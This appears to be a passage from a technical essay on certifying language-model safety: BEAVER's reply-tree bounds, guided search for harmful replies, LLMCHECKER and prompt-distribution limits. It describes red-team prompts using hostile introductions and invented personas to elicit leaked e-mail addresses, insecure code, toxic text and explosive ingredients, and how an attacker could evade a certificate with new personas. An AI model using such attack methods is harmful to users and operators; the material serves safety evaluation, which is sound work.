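A finite scope can still contain almost nothing of interest. Suppose a model gives the most likely next token a probability of 90% at every step. The most likely 32-token reply then has a probability of 3.4%, and the most likely 200-token reply less than one in a billion. At a threshold of 0.001, the scope would contain no complete replies longer than 65 tokens, even if the model often writes them.

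It is therefore important to track the probability outside the scope. If replies with a combined probability of 70% are acceptable, replies with 18% are unacceptable, and nobody has examined the remaining 12%, the chance of an acceptable reply is between 70% and 82%, whatever the unexamined replies contain.

### Searching the tree of replies

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that calculates such limits by building a tree of replies, starting from the empty reply. At each step, the tool takes the most probable unfinished reply and runs one forward pass to extend it by every possible next token. This is a form of branch and bound, applied to the output instead of the input.

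A toy model with three tokens shows how the limits move closer together. The tokens are a, b and an end marker, and a reply is unacceptable if it contains two b's in a row. For the first token, the probabilities are 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for the end marker. After an a, they are 0.1 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.8 for the end marker. After a b, they are 0.1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.4 for the end marker.

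The lower bound is the total probability of finished, acceptable replies. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of replies known to be unacceptable.

| Forward pass | Beginning extended | Its probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty reply | 1.00 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | a | 0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| 3 | b | 0.30 | 70% | 85% |
| 4 | aa | 0.06 | 74.8% | 85% |
| 5 | ab | 0.06 | 77.2% | 82% |
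| 6 | ba | 0.03 | 79.6% | 82% |

In the third pass, for example, the tool extends "b". The reply is just "b" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which raises the lower bound from 58% to 70%. The reply begins with "bb" with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Any such reply breaks the rule, whatever tokens follow, so the tool lowers the upper bound to 85% and does not extend "bb". The exact answer for this model is about 81.5%, which lies between the bounds throughout.

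The user sets a tolerance, and the search stops when no unfinished beginning has a probability above it. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search would stop after the third pass, and with 0.02 after the sixth. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method extending one beginning per forward pass can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes. Adding a token never makes a beginning more probable, so any such method has to extend every beginning whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

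The 1/e limit also applies to unfinished replies, but separately at each length, so with replies of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes. With a real vocabulary, each pass would add 100,000 or more branches to the tree, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 likeliest tokens at each step. It adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound, which keeps the result valid.

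### What BEAVER could decide

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model could reveal real e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company e-mails. In the code task, it continued a C or C++ program at a point where an insecure line was likely. In the toxicity task, it finished an offensive sentence. The oracles were a list of addresses, a set of code-checking rules and a toxicity classifier.

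Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. Replies could have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. The privacy task had a tolerance of 0.01 and a limit of 500 forward passes per prompt. The other two tasks had a tolerance of 0.001 and a limit of 2,500 passes per prompt.

The researchers classed a prompt as safe if the tool proved that the chance of an acceptable reply was at least 90%, and as risky if it proved that the chance was lower. If 90% lay between the tool's two bounds, the prompt remained undecided. Even a safe prompt could lead to an unacceptable reply up to one time in ten.

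For comparison, a second method sampled complete replies and added up the probabilities of the different ones it had seen. Its bounds are valid too, but it wastes effort whenever it draws a reply that it has already seen. The table gives the number of prompts in each class:

| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Code: undecided by sampling | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: undecided by sampling |
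|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 |

Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did on the toxicity task, and 1.2 times as many on the code task. The two methods reached nearly the same verdicts on the privacy task, where replies are short and a few addresses have most of the probability, but sampling needed about 13 times as many forward passes.

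Even so, BEAVER left 46% of the code cases and 21% of the toxicity cases undecided. Good behaviour can be especially hard to prove. Wadhwa and colleagues applied the tool to reasoning models and looked at cases where the written reasoning contained a decision to refuse a toxic request. For one model, BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only 1 of 301 such cases. A model can word a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so BEAVER leaves most of the probability unexamined.

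Lowering the tolerance helps, and its cost grows far more slowly than the cost of adding a token to a prompt. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, the results were:

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 100 | 24 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 104 | 53 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 108 | 93 | 99 |

The search at 0.01 found 100 of the 108 prompts that the search at 0.0001 proved to be risky. This resembles the small-scope hypothesis, with probable replies as the small cases. But a prompt counts as risky only if unacceptable replies make up more than 10% of the probability, so it isn't surprising that many of those replies are individually common. The figures don't show that rare failures also have common examples.

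The results apply to the model's unaltered probabilities. Many products sample more narrowly, which makes the search easier. When Qwen3-4B was checked with a typical narrower setting, only 9 of the 300 code prompts remained undecided. If the software always picks the likeliest token, each prompt has only one possible reply, so no prompt remains undecided. An operator therefore needs to check the setting the product uses.

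The mathematics is exact, but it has a small practical weakness because it relies on server probabilities that varied slightly between runs. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on three to six of the 300 prompts.

### Looking only for failures

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree, but to find a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. This only requires finding harmful replies and adding up their probabilities. The search can use any hint about where to look, because a bad hint wastes effort but can't make the bound wrong.

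Their hint comes from the network's internal numbers. They average these numbers over 64 harmful replies to the prompt and over 64 harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gives a harmful direction. The search then favours beginnings that are probable and whose internal numbers point in that direction.

In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. The oracle counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three listed chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies, which showed only that the probability of one was probably between 0 and 5.2%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 4.25 × 10^-7, or about one reply in 2.4 million. For another model and prompt, the lower bound was only 2.3 × 10^-14.

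These bounds can show that a harmful reply is possible, but not that a prompt is safe, because the replies that the search hasn't found could be harmful. In a later revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues compared this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, using their own implementation and about the same budget. It proved fewer prompts risky in every case, such as 20 versus 47 on toxicity with Gemma-3-12B.

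That comparison suits BEAVER because its threshold is a 10% failure rate. A failure with a probability of one in 2.4 million would be far below BEAVER's tolerance and would fall within the remainder it leaves unexamined. The guided search is more useful when a harm must never happen and the model will answer the same prompt millions of times.

### Keeping only the likeliest next tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies a probability threshold to each step instead of the whole reply. PCTL is a language for statements about systems that change at random, such as "the probability of ever reaching a state that contains a gendered word is below 1%". An existing program, Storm, can check such statements exactly if it is given every state and the probabilities of moving between them.

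Their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps that list short by taking the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, or until it has taken k of them. It puts all the other tokens into a single dead-end state. It then repeats this for each token it kept, up to a fixed length.

In one test, the models continued "The player won because" for five tokens. At each step, the tool kept tokens covering 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15 tokens. For Mistral-7B, this produced about 255,000 states, and the probability of a male term was 3.65%. Listing the states took more than six hours, and checking them took about seven more. Gemma-7B had only 94 states and took a few seconds, because its next tokens were much easier to predict. The longest continuations in the study had ten tokens, and for these the tool kept no more than three tokens per step.

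The result is exact for the shortened tree but not for the model. If each step keeps just 80% of the probability, the five-token paths total 0.8^5, or about 33%. The other 67% is in the dead-end states, and the cap of 15 tokens can make that share larger. A reported probability of zero therefore means that no kept path contained a gendered word. It would be safer to treat each result as a lower bound and add the dead-end probability to get an upper bound, as BEAVER does.

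A threshold at each step can also keep the wrong branches. Suppose the first token is "he" with probability 0.8 or "she" with probability 0.15. The 80% rule drops "she" and everything after it. If many tokens could follow "he", each with probability 0.01, the tool keeps 15 of them at each later step. After two such steps, it is following paths with probability 0.00008, even though it dropped one with probability 0.15. A threshold on the whole reply avoids this because it always keeps the more probable of two beginnings.

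### From one prompt to many

All three tools cover the replies to one prompt at a time. Changing a word in the prompt changes the probabilities of the replies, so the whole search has to start again.

Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sample 300 prompts for each task from a larger set. They prove a verdict for each sampled prompt, then use standard statistics to estimate a range for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. On the privacy task, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the set are risky for every model.

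The sets are quite small, with 10,000 prompts for privacy, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxicity. Each prompt combines a request with one of 100 to 200 hostile introductions. With many prompts running at once, BEAVER averaged 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt and less than five seconds per prompt in the other sets. At that speed, checking all three sets in full, without sampling, would take about 12 hours for one model.

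The same calculation applies to a scope that combines a limit on prompt length with a tolerance for replies. For replies of up to 32 tokens, at about 4.5 seconds per prompt, all 100,000 one-token prompts would take roughly five days on one H100. All 10 billion two-token prompts would take about 12.5 million hours and cost around $25 million at Grok 4's rates. This is expensive for such short prompts, but it would cover far more of what the model can say than one fixed reply per prompt does. Many of the results would probably be undecided.

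### Can probability bound the prompts too?

The 1/e argument works for prompts as well as replies, and the earlier definition of natural text used it with a threshold of one in 10 billion. But at 3.7 bits per token, a typical 20-token prompt has a probability of about 5 × 10^-23, which is two trillion times too small to qualify. The scope would contain stock phrases and leave out most of what people write.

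Lowering the threshold enough to admit typical 20-token prompts would admit far too many prompts to run. Tracking the probability outside the scope doesn't help, because nearly all the probability would be there, and the bounds on the chance of failure would stay close to 0 and 100%.

BEAVER avoids this problem because the replies it examines are short and often predictable. When a model leaks an e-mail address, for example, a few addresses may account for most of the probability. Prompts are harder to predict because a person could ask about anything.

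Prompts and replies also differ in where they come from. The software draws replies from the same probabilities that BEAVER examines, so if the unexamined replies have a combined probability of 2%, users will see one of them about 2% of the time. Prompts come from users rather than from the reference model, so the model's probabilities are at best a guess about what users will send, and the guess may be badly wrong for some of them.

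Suppose a prompt drawn from the assumed distribution leads to a failure with probability r. If real users never send any prompt more than M times as often as the distribution predicts, their failure rate is at most M × r. If r is one in a billion and M is 10, that rate is at most one in 100 million, so it stays low even when the assumed distribution is moderately wrong.

An attacker can make M enormous by finding one failing 20-token prompt of typical probability and sending it every time. The prompt is then about 2 × 10^22 times as common as it would be under the distribution, and the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which is uninformative.

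Wadhwa and colleagues include known attacks in the distribution, which covers an attacker who reuses them. Their toxicity prompts start from ten invented personas, with up to 20 extra instructions mixed in. But an attacker can write a new persona, and a certificate for the original ten does not limit how often the new one will succeed.
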